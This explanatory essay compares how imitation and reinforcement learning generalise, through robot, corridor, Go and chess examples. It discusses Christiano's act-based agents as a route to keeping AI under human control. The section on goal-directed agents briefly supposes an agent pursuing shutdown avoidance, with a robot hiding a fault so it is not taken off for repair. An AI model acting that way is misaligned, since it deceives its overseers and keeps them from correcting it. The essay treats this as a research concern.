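# Does imitation generalise to new domains as well as reinforcement learning? Act-based and goal-directed agents

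## Imitators, reinforcement learners and act-based agents

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways of training a machine to act. In imitation learning, the machine receives examples of someone doing a task, and training pushes it towards doing what that person would do. In reinforcement learning, the machine tries actions without being shown the right one and receives a score, and training pushes it towards the actions that scored well. Both methods are decades old, and engineers have used them on robots, game-playing programs and language models.

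Imitation and reinforcement learning might differ in how they handle kinds of situations that were absent from training. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disputes the natural guess that an imitator has nothing to copy there, while a reinforcement learner can find a new way to earn reward. He argues that working out what an expert would do in an unfamiliar setting is about as hard as working out what would earn reward in it. A critic holds that imitation can take over a worker's actions but not the job of working out how to meet a goal. The answer helps determine whether a capable machine needs a long-term goal.

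### One robot, two ways to train it

At each moment, a robot that carries boxes around a warehouse is in some *situation* (textbooks usually say "state"), which includes its position, its load, what its cameras show and which order comes next. It then takes an *action*, such as turning left or slowing down. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which may fix one action for each state or give every action a probability. At a blind corner, for instance, the policy might give "slow down" a probability of 0.9 and "keep going" 0.1.

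*Reward* is a number that the robot receives after each step, such as 10 points for a delivered box or minus 50 for a collision, under a scoring rule that somebody has to write. The *expert* is the agent that the robot copies, such as an experienced driver who steers it by remote control for a month while a computer logs every move. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) counts any proficient agent, human or not, or several together, as an expert, and adds that an imitator is not generally meant to do better than its expert.

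Behaviour cloning is the simplest imitation method. It treats the driver's log as a set of worked answers and fits a policy to them:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the log, and each entry $(s,a)$ pairs a situation $s$ with the action $a$ that the driver took. The policy $\pi$ has adjustable numbers $\theta$, which in practice are the weights of a neural network. So $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's action in that situation, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the log. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. An entry scores about −0.1 if the policy gave the driver's action a probability of 0.9, and −4.6 if it gave it 0.01. *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (2026)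 uses the objective in this form. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), minimises the negative of this objective, which is equivalent.

Reinforcement learning maximises something else:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\big]$$

A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of situations and actions from start to finish, such as one shift on the warehouse floor. $T$ is the number of steps in it, and $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards at each step, numbered from zero. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a 10-point delivery adds 6.6 to the total at step 4 but only 4.3 at step 8, so the robot earns more by delivering sooner. With $\gamma = 1$, the two deliveries count equally. We average over the trajectories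 the policy produces because chance affects both the robot's choices and how the warehouse responds.

The same neural network could be used in either formula, but the two rely on different evidence. The cloning objective contains the driver's actions and no reward, so it gives as much credit for reproducing the driver's bad habits as for reproducing the good ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) states the method's underlying assumption that the expert acts optimally. The reinforcement objective uses rewards instead of demonstrations, so the robot has to discover good actions for itself, often from rewards that arrive long after the actions that led to them. If a clerk finds a crushed box at the loading dock, one of the thousand steps before that was the mistake, but the score does not identify which.

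The averages also cover different situations, since cloning averages over those the driver got into and reinforcement learning averages over those the robot's own actions lead to. Gao and colleagues conclude that a small error can take a cloned policy into situations that are not in the log, so a close fit to the log does not guarantee that the policy will finish the job.

Neither formula covers its whole field. Imitation also includes inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the expert's behaviour to infer the reward the expert seems to pursue. Reinforcement learning does not always need live practice, since Gao and colleagues note that it can work from stored records of past actions and their outcomes. The two therefore differ in the signal they learn from, which is what the expert did for imitation and how well things turned out for reinforcement learning.

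### What counts as a new domain

A *new domain* is a kind of situation that was absent from the learner's training. This definition is vague, since even two mornings in the same warehouse differ, and much of the disagreement about generalisation comes from people imagining different degrees of change from training.

A small shift would be a new layout. The manager moves the shelves, and the robot has to carry the same boxes along different aisles, using only skills it has already practised. A large shift would be a job nobody demonstrated. For example, a drum of cleaning fluid starts to leak, and the robot, which has only ever moved boxes, has to respond sensibly.

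Gao and colleagues sort the changes a robot may face by kind: a new task, a changed environment, or a new body with different arms and reach. They also ask evaluators to distinguish a robot that acquires a new skill from one that selects or recombines skills it already has. This distinction matters because a robot can succeed at "new tasks" using only familiar skills. In one of their examples, a system named ICRT controls a robot arm and takes on new tasks after a single demonstration, even with unfamiliar objects, and with no change to its weights. But the tasks all reused pick-and-place and poking movements from its training, so the tests didn't show how it would cope with a new type of movement.

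In either kind of new domain, people judge the learner on situations that its training never scored. The driver's log has no entry with a leaking drum, so the cloning objective has no term for that case. The reinforcement learner never met a leaking drum either, so its total reward included nothing for handling one. The scoring rule may well apply to the drum, since collisions can still be scored, but the rule is part of the training set-up, and the robot takes only $\theta$ onto the floor. Many different settings of $\theta$ would have done equally well in training but would make the robot act quite differently around a chemical spill. Neither formula determines which of them the robot ended up with, because that depends on what its network learned during training.

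A robot might handle the drum properly at the first attempt, or only after fifty practice spills with an engineer scoring each one. It performs well in the end either way, but only success at the first attempt shows that the original training carried over. A robot that handles the drum well, with or without practice, may or may not be pursuing a goal, and describing that difference requires separate terms.

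### Act-based and goal-directed agents

In the mid-2010s Christiano wrote a series of posts on how to keep advanced AI under human control. One of them, preserved as *Act based agents* on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles, groups three designs he had been working on under the name "act-based agents". In the fuller copy from Arbital, an *approval-directed agent* takes the action its user would most approve of, an *imitation learner* takes the action the user would tell it to take, and a *narrow value learner* takes the action the user would prefer it to take.

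The three kinds of act-based agent sound similar but can act differently, for example when a fallen pallet blocks a warehouse robot's aisle. The imitation learner predicts what its supervisor would tell it to do and does that. The approval-directed agent estimates how highly the supervisor would rate each available move on reflection and takes the highest-rated one, which might be a move the supervisor would not have thought of. The narrow value learner works out what the supervisor is trying to get done this morning, perhaps shipping an order by noon without blocking the fire exit, and acts on that.

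Christiano also gives everyday examples of narrow values in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. A machine might learn that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and does not want to inconvenience anyone, or that the user wants to fix one bug without introducing others. He contrasts this with an ambitious learner that knows its user's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing them after the user's death. Such a machine might spend months on subgoals that the user would never have chosen. The act-based designs follow only the user's short-term preferences about what the machine does now.

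A *goal-directed agent* chooses actions by how much it expects them to contribute to an outcome it pursues. Suppose the warehouse system aims to ship as many boxes as possible this year. When it decides what to do with the pallet, it compares every option by its effect on the yearly total, and the supervisor's opinion counts only to the extent that it affects that total. Some aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with almost any long-term goal. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals. A robot that hides a fault because a repair would take it off the floor for a week has acquired one. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano worries about the same pattern in much more capable agents. His concern is that if artificial agents pursue their own objectives and are as smart as people, their goals may shape the future as much as human goals do.

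"Act-based" and "goal-directed" describe how a finished system picks its actions, while the two formulas describe how training picks $\theta$. Reinforcement learning therefore need not produce a goal-directed agent, although Gammelli and colleagues, in standard textbook language, write that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. An engineer could use reinforcement learning to build an act-based agent by making each step's reward the supervisor's rating of that step and setting $\gamma$ to 0, so that nothing later counts. Whether a sufficiently good imitator must turn out goal-directed is disputed.

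Christiano placed act-based and goal-directed agents on a scale from narrow to broad preferences, without claiming a sharp border between them. In his example, a machine chooses a move in chess. Its user can have preferences about single steps in the thinking that produces the move, the move itself (castling looks best), what follows from it (the bishop should survive), the game (a win), the immediate results of winning (people will respect the research team), and distant results (a fulfilling life). Act-based agents belong somewhere near the narrow end and classical goal-directed agents near the broad end, but many things change between them, and Christiano admitted that "it's not entirely clear what the key difference is." He did not know where on the scale outcomes stop being robust to errors or where learning stops being feasible.

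This is a gap in the proposal, because "win this game" is normally considered a goal but is also a fairly short-term preference. Anyone who calls a machine act-based rather than goal-directed has to say how far along the chess player's list its preferences extend.

### Why the reach of imitation matters

In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano argued that imitation was already a dominant way of training machines, although people in the field seldom described it that way. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. His main exceptions were reinforcement learning and game-playing programs. Even there he saw interest in imitation, because it is hard to write a reward that produces the desired behaviour outside simple, well-defined domains.

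Developers train today's language models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. A model begins by learning to predict the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing. This is the cloning formula again, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the imitation on chosen example answers. Reinforcement learning then scores the model's complete attempts, known as rollouts, and makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Robot builders often follow the same order, and Gao and colleagues describe policies that start from imitation and then improve through rewards. So when a finished model copes well with something unfamiliar, we can't tell from its success alone which stage of training was responsible.

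How well imitation generalises is important for safety. If it carries over to new domains as well as reinforcement learning does, designers need not give a machine a long-term goal to get capable behaviour from it. In Arbital's *Research directions in AI control*, Christiano preferred the act-based approach, partly because many of the apparent problems of AI control seemed specific to goal-directed systems, and partly because researchers could start on it with existing techniques. Cohen and Hutter go further in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction.

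Even if they are right, companies will use something else if imitators fail as soon as they enter unfamiliar domains, and the conclusion will then be of little use. The difficulty Christiano expected with scaling up imitation was that it might stop working, so that developers would replace it or add to it.

All three act-based designs are also limited by their user's foresight, as Christiano acknowledged. He answered that the user can consult other act-based agents, take days over a choice that a machine makes in seconds, or hand the judgement to people they trust. These measures may be enough for carrying boxes, but they are less obviously enough for work whose difficulty lies entirely in foresight.

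## The claim that copying replaces workers but not planners

In the mid-2010s, a commenter on Christiano's post about his research priorities for AI control objected to his preference for act-based agents. The commenter thought such agents would make good "human replacements" but poor "human meta-replacements", and used an Amazon warehouse to explain the difference. Filling orders there involves three jobs: bringing a worker and a crate of goods together, moving a single item from the crate into the order box, and arranging the building to make the first two jobs as cheap as possible.

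Robots already did the first job. The critic thought imitation suited the second, because a robot with eyes and hands about as good as a person's could pick items much as a person does. Organising the building seemed a different kind of problem, one that takes cost functions (formulas that score each possible arrangement), models, simulation, calculation and search. The critic thought creativity mattered most in this job and doubted that a system trained to copy could supply it.

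A human replacement does the same work the worker did, while a meta-replacement takes over deciding what work there is to do. In a warehouse, for example, a planner may halve the walking by moving the best-selling goods next to the packing tables, an idea that isn't contained in a recording of people walking, however long.

One way to interpret the comment's contrast is as replacing human actions versus replacing human goals. This fits imperfectly because the planner in the example doesn't choose the goal. The company has already decided that it wants low costs, and the machine would take over working out which actions would achieve that.

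Planners are people, so a company could record them too. Suppose it has 200 warehouses, each with a floor plan. Half of the planners put heavy goods by the north door and half by the south door, each because of the traffic outside. A cloned policy that has learned how often planners choose each door, but not why, will give each door a probability of 0.5, so it will have a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door at warehouse 201. To do better, it has to learn what the planners were taking into account. Christiano replied that an imitator could also use simulation and cost functions to work out what the expert would do.

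The critic agreed that a system that only manages a warehouse seemed easier to make safe than one with a general instruction to make money. But the critic also thought that the opportunity and the danger of AI both come from its ability to extrapolate into situations nobody has seen. If so, removing that ability for safety would also leave the system unable to do a planner's work.

### Interpolation and extrapolation

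Interpolation means estimating a value between recorded cases, and extrapolation means estimating one beyond them. Suppose the driver's log has the robot moving at 1 metre per second in aisles 2 metres wide and at 2 metres per second in aisles 3 metres wide. A straight line through these points gives 1.5 metres per second for an aisle 2.5 metres wide, which is an interpolation. Extending the line to a loading bay 6 metres wide is an extrapolation, and it gives 5 metres per second, which could tip the load. The critic expected imitators to be "interpolative systems", good at interpolation and poor at extrapolation.

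The distinction is clear for a single measurement, but a robot's cameras supply thousands. If each of 1,000 independent measurements has a 99% chance of falling within its recorded range, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 23,000. On a strict definition, a picking robot therefore extrapolates with almost every new crate, yet picking was the critic's example of a job that imitation can handle. The robot can still succeed if its network has learned to respond to features that recur, such as the edge of a box, because the new crate shares those features with the old ones. It would take experiments to determine whether floor plans have features of that kind.

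Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty, since its policy can be the same type of network. A planning program can handle new problems by searching. Suppose it has to assign 20 groups of products to 20 zones, which allows about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The program can generate arrangements nobody has tried, simulate a month of orders in each and keep the one with the lowest cost. It needs no example of a good floor plan, but it does need a correct cost function and a simulator that stays accurate for unusual layouts. The critic's objection is most convincing as a comparison between a program that searches for ways to meet a stated goal and a policy that holds only learned responses, whether imitation or reinforcement learning produced that policy.

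### Actions and goals in a corridor

Computer scientists had argued for describing tasks by goals rather than actions well before this exchange. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treated the reward as the most succinct and transferable description of a task. "Succinct" means that stating what counts as success takes fewer words than listing what to do in every situation, and "transferable" means that the statement remains correct when the surroundings change.

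A small example shows how transfer can work and how it can fail. A robot moves along a corridor of seven cells, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right, to fetch a parcel. In the recordings, the parcel is always in cell 7. The driver starts once from each of the cells 1 to 6 and goes straight to the parcel, so the log holds 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 entries, all with the action "right". A policy that chooses "right" with probability 1 in every cell fits this log perfectly.

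Then someone puts the parcel in cell 1 and the robot in cell 4. If the robot has learned only the action, it goes right, reaches the end wall and never finds the parcel. If it has learned the goal "reach the parcel", has a map and can plan, it goes left and arrives in three steps.

But the log doesn't say that the goal was to reach the parcel. With $s$ for the robot's cell and $p$ for the parcel's cell, at least two rewards explain the driver's behaviour:

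$$R_{\text{parcel}}(s,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=p\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\qquad R_{7}(s,p)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s=7\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In all 21 entries $p$ equals 7, so the two formulas give identical numbers throughout and recommend identical actions. Bayes' rule, which sets out how evidence $D$ should change the odds between two explanations, then gives

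$$\frac{P(R_{\text{parcel}}\mid D)}{P(R_{7}\mid D)}=\underbrace{\frac{P(D\mid R_{\text{parcel}})}{P(D\mid R_{7})}}_{=\,1}\times\frac{P(R_{\text{parcel}})}{P(R_{7})}$$

The driver's recordings don't change the odds between "the parcel" and "cell 7" as the driver's goal. Nor would any number of further recordings with the parcel in cell 7, but one with the parcel somewhere else would show which is right. Without such a recording, any tendency to infer "the parcel" rather than "cell 7" has to come from the designer's assumptions or from how the network learns.

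A reward of zero everywhere also fits, in a sense, because it makes every action equally good, so moving right is never a mistake. Designers can rule it out by assuming that a driver with nothing to gain would choose at random. Twenty-one moves to the right would then have a probability of 1 in 2²¹, or about one in two million. But this assumption doesn't help designers distinguish a reward for the parcel from a reward for cell 7.

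| What the robot takes into the changed corridor | What happens from cell 4, with the parcel in cell 1 |
|---|---|
| The copied action "go right" | It goes to cell 7 and fails |
| The goal "reach cell 7", a map and a planner | It goes to cell 7 and fails |
| The goal "reach the parcel", a map and a planner | It goes to cell 1 and succeeds |
| A policy from reinforcement learning, with no further practice | It depends on what the network learned, since "go right" earned full reward in training |

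The last row matters for comparing imitation with reinforcement learning. An engineer who trains the robot by reinforcement may reward it for reaching the parcel, but always going right earns the full reward in training. If the robot has only its policy, it may well go right when the parcel is on the left, as reinforcement learners did in the video game CoinRun. The corridor example therefore supports giving the robot an explicit goal and the means to plan for it, provided the goal is the right one, but it is a poor argument for choosing reinforcement learning over imitation.

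The corridor is also a weak test of succinctness, because the correct policy, "step towards the parcel", is as short as the correct goal. An imitator that can see the parcel might learn that rule and succeed. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that mazes are different. A machine can learn what counts as success in a maze from some routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, marked as better than anything else. To learn the policy directly, it needs evidence about which way to turn in every cell except the exit. A maze of 20 by 20 cells therefore requires 399 separate lessons for one exit, and moving the exit changes many of them.

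### When judging is easier than producing

The maze appears in a footnote to an argument about language models. Developers often have records of which of two answers people preferred, and can use them in two ways. Offline training adjusts the language model directly to make preferred answers more probable than rejected ones. Online training first builds a *reward model*, a second network that scores answers, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high-scoring answers. Online training usually works better, and Swamy and colleagues try to explain why.

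Both methods learn from comparisons rather than by copying an expert's answers, so neither is imitation in the plain sense. But Swamy and colleagues say that analogous arguments apply to supervised fine-tuning. They also ask what a machine gains by learning a standard of success before working out how to behave, a question close to the critic's.

In theory it might gain nothing. The reward model learns from the same comparisons that the offline method uses, and processing data can lose information but can't create any. The mathematics points the same way. Both methods start from a standard model of how people choose:

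$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2)=\sigma\big(r(\xi_1)-r(\xi_2)\big)$$

Here $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ are two complete answers to one question, $r$ gives each a score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points more than the other, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. In the online method, $r$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer. In the offline method, stripped to its essentials, it is the sum of the language model's own log-probabilities for each word:

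$$r_\pi(\xi)=\sum_{h}\log \pi(a_h\mid s_h)$$

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes lead to the same policy if training finds the exact optimum and the two versions of $r$ can express the same set of scoring rules.

Their experiments gave a different result. They trained models from the open Pythia family to summarise forum posts, using the same starting model, human comparisons, optimiser and optimiser settings for online and offline training. In the online version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data changed. A model that had finished offline training also improved after a round of online training, without any new human judgements.

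Further tests gave evidence against several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of training examples made almost no difference, though it should have helped if the extra samples alone explained the benefit. Reward models also kept their advantage when every summary in the data came from one model, though they should have lost it if it came from their ability to absorb more varied data.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. The reward model learns a fairly simple standard, so reinforcement learning has to search only the policies that are best by some simple standard, which are far fewer than all possible policies. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the language model. A reward model larger than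 the language model brought no visible benefit.

This argument is close to Ng and Russell's from 2000 but differs in one assumption. Swamy and colleagues read Ng and Russell as assuming that there are far fewer candidate rewards than candidate policies. That assumption fails for modern reward models, which are as large as the language models they train. Swamy and colleagues instead assume that a large network needs fewer examples to learn a simple rule than a complicated one. They cite a good deal of research that suggests this is true, but researchers disagree about why.

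If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage wherever judging an output is as hard as producing it. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, they asked for two-word summaries, less than a tenth of the usual maximum length, which leaves few choices to plan. The advantage shrank to about 1%. In the other, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which essentially counts how many words appear in the same order as in a human-written reference summary. A judge has to know the reference text to do this, and anyone who knows that text can write it out. Online training brought no improvement here, but another pass of offline training helped slightly, so the models still had room to improve.

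These two results are the best evidence in the paper, because the hypothesis predicted them and could have failed. They aren't conclusive, because a two-word summary leaves little room for one answer to be much better than another, so the gap could shrink whatever usually causes it. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they tried and failed to refute the hypothesis.

The link to new domains is weaker, because the task was the same throughout. Swamy and colleagues came closest to a change of domain when they had reward models rank summaries from language models that had not produced the preference data. Reward models that scored whole answers did this better than those built from word-by-word probabilities, but the paper also notes that neither policies nor reward models seem to generalise very well beyond their training data. Under their hypothesis, the advantage also depends on limited data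 and would vanish with unlimited examples, since these would establish the right action in every situation. A new domain has no examples, which should favour a learner with a simple standard of success, as long as that standard is still correct there and the learner can search for actions that meet it.

The warehouse planner fits this account well, since it is easy to add up the walking distances in one floor plan but hard to find the best of 2.4 × 10¹⁸ plans. Picking fits it too, which is a problem for the critic. Anyone can see whether the item is in the box, but the finger movements that put it there are hard to produce. If reinforcement learning has an advantage because results are easy to judge, it should help with the worker's job as well as the planner's. How well imitation does at picking would then depend mostly on the number of demonstrations.

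### AlphaGo Zero

Success in the board game Go is also easy to recognise and hard to achieve, and Go is the best-known case of a machine doing better without human examples. AlphaGo, made by the AI company DeepMind, was the first program to beat a world champion, and it started by learning from thousands of games by human amateurs and professionals. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games, but began with random moves and learned by playing against itself. DeepMind (2017) reported that it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion.

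That score isn't a clean test of imitation against reinforcement, because the older program had also improved by playing against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They trained a network of the same design as their self-taught one to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but played worse. The cloning objective rewards that kind of prediction, so a learner can do very well on it and still lose games.

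Go wasn't a new domain for either network, though. The board and rules were the same in training as in the matches, and AlphaGo Zero had practised extensively. Individual positions were often new, but the program was never tested on its first attempt at a different game. The result shows that copying can hold a learner back where a reliable score and plenty of practice are available. It also depended on a perfect simulator, which was possible because the rules of Go determine exactly what follows from each move, whereas someone planning a warehouse has to estimate how customers and staff will behave.

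In another online discussion of imitation, a commenter argued that people can extend their judgements of success further than their sense of normal behaviour. They might happily reward a machine for winning at chess, getting them to their destination "safe and sound" or curing malaria, even if they would not have taken any of the same steps themselves. This is persuasive for chess, where the rules define a win in any position. "Safe and sound" is more open to interpretation. For malaria, a reward based only on counting infections would miss the cure's other effects on the patient, which matter a good deal. How far a reward extends to new cases depends on how much of what people care about is included in its definition.

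### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The contrast between copied actions and goals overlooks inverse reinforcement learning, which usually counts as imitation but infers a goal. A machine that infers what the driver was trying to achieve, and then plans for it, may take steps the driver would never have thought of. The warehouse critic's objection therefore applies most directly to behaviour cloning.

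However, designers often use the inferred reward only to reproduce the expert's performance in the original setting, and don't expect it to hold elsewhere. Some versions, such as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, aim to infer a reward that carries over to new environments. One could reasonably say that these methods go beyond imitation, in which case the dispute is partly about what to call them.

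A method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng lets a learner use rewards without ever settling on the true one. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* presents it as a game between a learner, Arthur, and an evaluator, Eva. Eva searches a list of possible rewards for one by which the expert does better than Arthur. Arthur then changes his policy to do well by that reward, and Eva looks for another. When she can no longer find one, Arthur does about as well as the expert by every reward on the list, including the true one if the list contains it. In the corridor, the list could include both "reach the parcel" and "reach cell 7". A robot that always goes right would do as well as the expert by both, but Eva would have tested it only in the corridor with the parcel in cell 7.

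The ambiguity gets worse if the expert makes mistakes. A driver who always takes the best action for some reward behaves exactly like a driver who always takes the worst action for the opposite reward. To infer a goal, a designer has to assume something about the expert's competence, and can't check that assumption from the recordings alone.

In an online debate among AI safety researchers about inferring human values, one participant said that one reason to prefer predicting people's behaviour is that short-term predictions can be checked against what people then do. But if a procedure infers the wrong values from someone's behaviour, nothing reveals the error, so its designers would have to get human psychology right at the first attempt.

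Another participant was more hopeful, arguing that if we met a cooperative alien species, thousands of brilliant people working for generations could presumably learn its values, and that a machine might learn ours in the same way. The participant also described how the machine could allow for human mistakes. Suppose a patient who believes in homeopathy takes a homeopathic pill when there is no time to think, but chooses conventional medicine after working through the evidence. An observer who gives more weight to the considered choice will conclude that the patient wanted to get well and was wrong to think the homeopathic pill would help.

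Christiano doubted that there is always a fixed set of preferences to find. People's preferences change over time and depend on the options in front of them, and a person may be more like a committee whose members haven't agreed. He accepted that inferring goals might be a useful ingredient, but was sceptical of extracting a person's values directly from their behaviour.

The point about testing is strong for someone's values as a whole, since we could not confirm by experiment that a machine had got them right. It is weaker for a parcel in a corridor, because a designer can put the parcel in cell 1, ask the driver to fetch it and watch which way the driver goes. Until someone does that, a prediction of the driver's next move is as untested as the inferred goal, and the same demonstration would test both.

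## The reply that both learners face the same question

Christiano replied cautiously to the warehouse critic that neither learner has trained in the new domain. When a reinforcement learner meets the leaking drum, it has to work out which behaviour would earn reward, so it must reason about where the fluid will spread and whether a wheel will slip in it. An imitator has to work out what the driver would do or approve of. That takes much the same reasoning, because a sensible driver's choice also depends on where the fluid will spread. Christiano thought the two questions looked similarly difficult and that designers could use the same algorithmic ingredients for both.

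He gave no proof of this judgement. How convincing it is depends on what an imitator can use to make its predictions and on how closely the expert's choices follow the reward.

### Planning as a way to predict an expert

Christiano replied that a learner can use cost functions, simulation and search to predict an expert as well as to earn reward. In *Against mimicry*, he also says that a planning algorithm may help to predict which plan a person will follow. For example, a program could predict which door the planner of warehouse 201 will choose for heavy goods by simulating the traffic at both doors and naming the one with the shorter queue. A program that minimises costs would run the same simulation and pick the same door.

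Robot builders already combined planning with imitation. *An Invitation to Imitation* (2015) warns that a robot often performs poorly and short-sightedly if it learns only to react and ignores the planning algorithms engineers usually build on. Those algorithms need a cost function, which is slow to write by hand, so researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to learn one.

Imitation can use the same algorithms as reinforcement learning and still need more computation. Ho, Gupta and Ermon observe in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* that earlier imitation algorithms typically had to solve a sequence of planning or reinforcement learning problems. This made them unsuitable for large environments, and their results could get much worse if they solved any of those problems imperfectly. Ho and his co-authors therefore developed alternatives.

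Christiano gave a fuller version of his argument in *Learn policies or goals?*, which defends approval-directed agents against the objection that goals are easier to learn than policies. He asks the reader to imagine trying to earn the approval of an alien overseer. One simple strategy is to watch the aliens, use inverse reinforcement learning to infer what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent could do the same, so in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as an agent that follows this strategy. It would need only a little feedback on individual decisions, enough to confirm that the overseer approves of actions with desired outcomes, and it could learn what those outcomes are from ordinary observations of people.

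Christiano argues against simply building the goal-learner because an approval-directed agent can treat the inferred goal as an approximation and depart from it when it predicts that its users would object.

The argument shows that a good strategy is available to the learner, but not that training will find it. In the corridor, a suitable rule was available to both kinds of learner, but training could just as well leave either with "go right". This gap doesn't favour either side.

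### The same dispute one level down

The critic could reply that an imitator that runs simulations has to choose which ones to run, and that something inside it must guide that choice, most obviously a goal such as low cost. Christiano anticipated this reply and said that it would only restart the discussion, this time about how the imitator chooses simulations.

A human planner with 20 groups of products to place simulates only some of the possible arrangements. She puts the best-selling goods near the packing tables, simulates a month of orders, notices a queue in one aisle and moves a single group. Each of these steps is an action, so an imitator could predict which arrangement she would test next, and an approval-directed agent could test the one she would rate as most worth testing. If the critic says that predicting her next test also takes planning, Christiano can give the same answer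 about the smaller steps in that planning.

The descent has to stop at steps simple enough for a network to produce directly. Elsewhere Christiano mentioned another researcher's rule of thumb that a network can learn directly whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second, which suggests where that point might be. In the same discussion he accepted that hard problems will probably need machinery optimised towards some consequence, and that reinforcement learning will have to train at least part of it. His reply leaves open whether a capable imitator has something like a goal inside it, and whether that would be dangerous. But it weakens the critic's inference from "this job needs planning" to "imitation can't do it", since the steps inside a reinforcement learner's planning need guiding too.

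One difference remains at the lower level because the company's records contain finished floor plans but not the thoughts that produced them. A reward for the finished plan can train every step that led to it, whereas an imitator needs examples of the steps. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano suggested collecting each step together with an explanation of why it is desirable. For example, a Go program could learn to predict both moves and human judgements about which groups of stones will survive. He accepted that this requires more elaborate training data.

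### A model of a fallible expert

A standard formula makes the comparison more precise. It gives the probability that an expert in situation $s$ takes action $a$:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing well from then on. The number $\beta$, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality. *Human irrationality* (2021) explains that the expert chooses uniformly at random when $\beta$ is 0 and approaches perfect choice as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

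Suppose the driver can either stop short of the spill, with a $Q$ of 1, or drive through it, with a $Q$ of 0. The driver then stops with probability $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+1)$. The last column below shows how quickly small differences in reliability compound over a shift with 20 such choices.

| $\beta$ | Probability of the better action | Chance of 20 better choices in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | about 1 in a million |
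| 1 | 0.731 | about 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.993 | about 87% |

At $\beta=5$, predicting the driver and maximising reward give almost the same answer. As $\beta \to \infty$, the answers become identical, except when two actions are equally good and the expert may take either.

For smaller values of $\beta$, the formula shows how the two tasks are related:

$$\ln\frac{P(a_1\mid s)}{P(a_2\mid s)}=\beta\,\big[Q(s,a_1)-Q(s,a_2)\big]$$

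Maximising reward only requires knowing which $Q$ is larger. Predicting the driver exactly requires knowing this too, because the driver is more likely to take the better action, but it also requires knowing the size of the gap and the value of $\beta$. Exact prediction is therefore at least as demanding as maximising reward in this model. An imitator that uses $\beta=5$ when the true value is 1 still identifies the better action, but its average score on the cloning objective is −1.35, while the best possible score is −0.58.

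The imitator doesn't have to reproduce the driver's slips when it acts. It drives through the spill 27% of the time if it samples from the predicted probabilities at $\beta=1$, but it stops every time if it always takes the most probable action. Something similar happens in chess with Maia, a family of neural networks that learned to predict the moves of human players at particular levels on the website Lichess. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the weakest Maia networks stick closely to their most probable moves, they seem to play better than the people they imitate, because the players' individual mistakes average out.

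The formula is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several theoretical justifications for it, including a model in which people spend energy finding out which choice is best. But it argues that inferring what people value requires richer models of their limits. The formula makes worse mistakes less likely. It does not account for a driver who consistently underestimates spills, and an imitator would have to learn such a habit separately.

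### Search as a predictor of chess and Go players

Christiano's claim that planning can help to predict an expert is convenient to test in games. Jacob and colleagues took the Maia networks and added a search that simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. An adjustable weight kept the search close to Maia's predictions of human moves. They measured how often the program's first choice matched the move the person had played.

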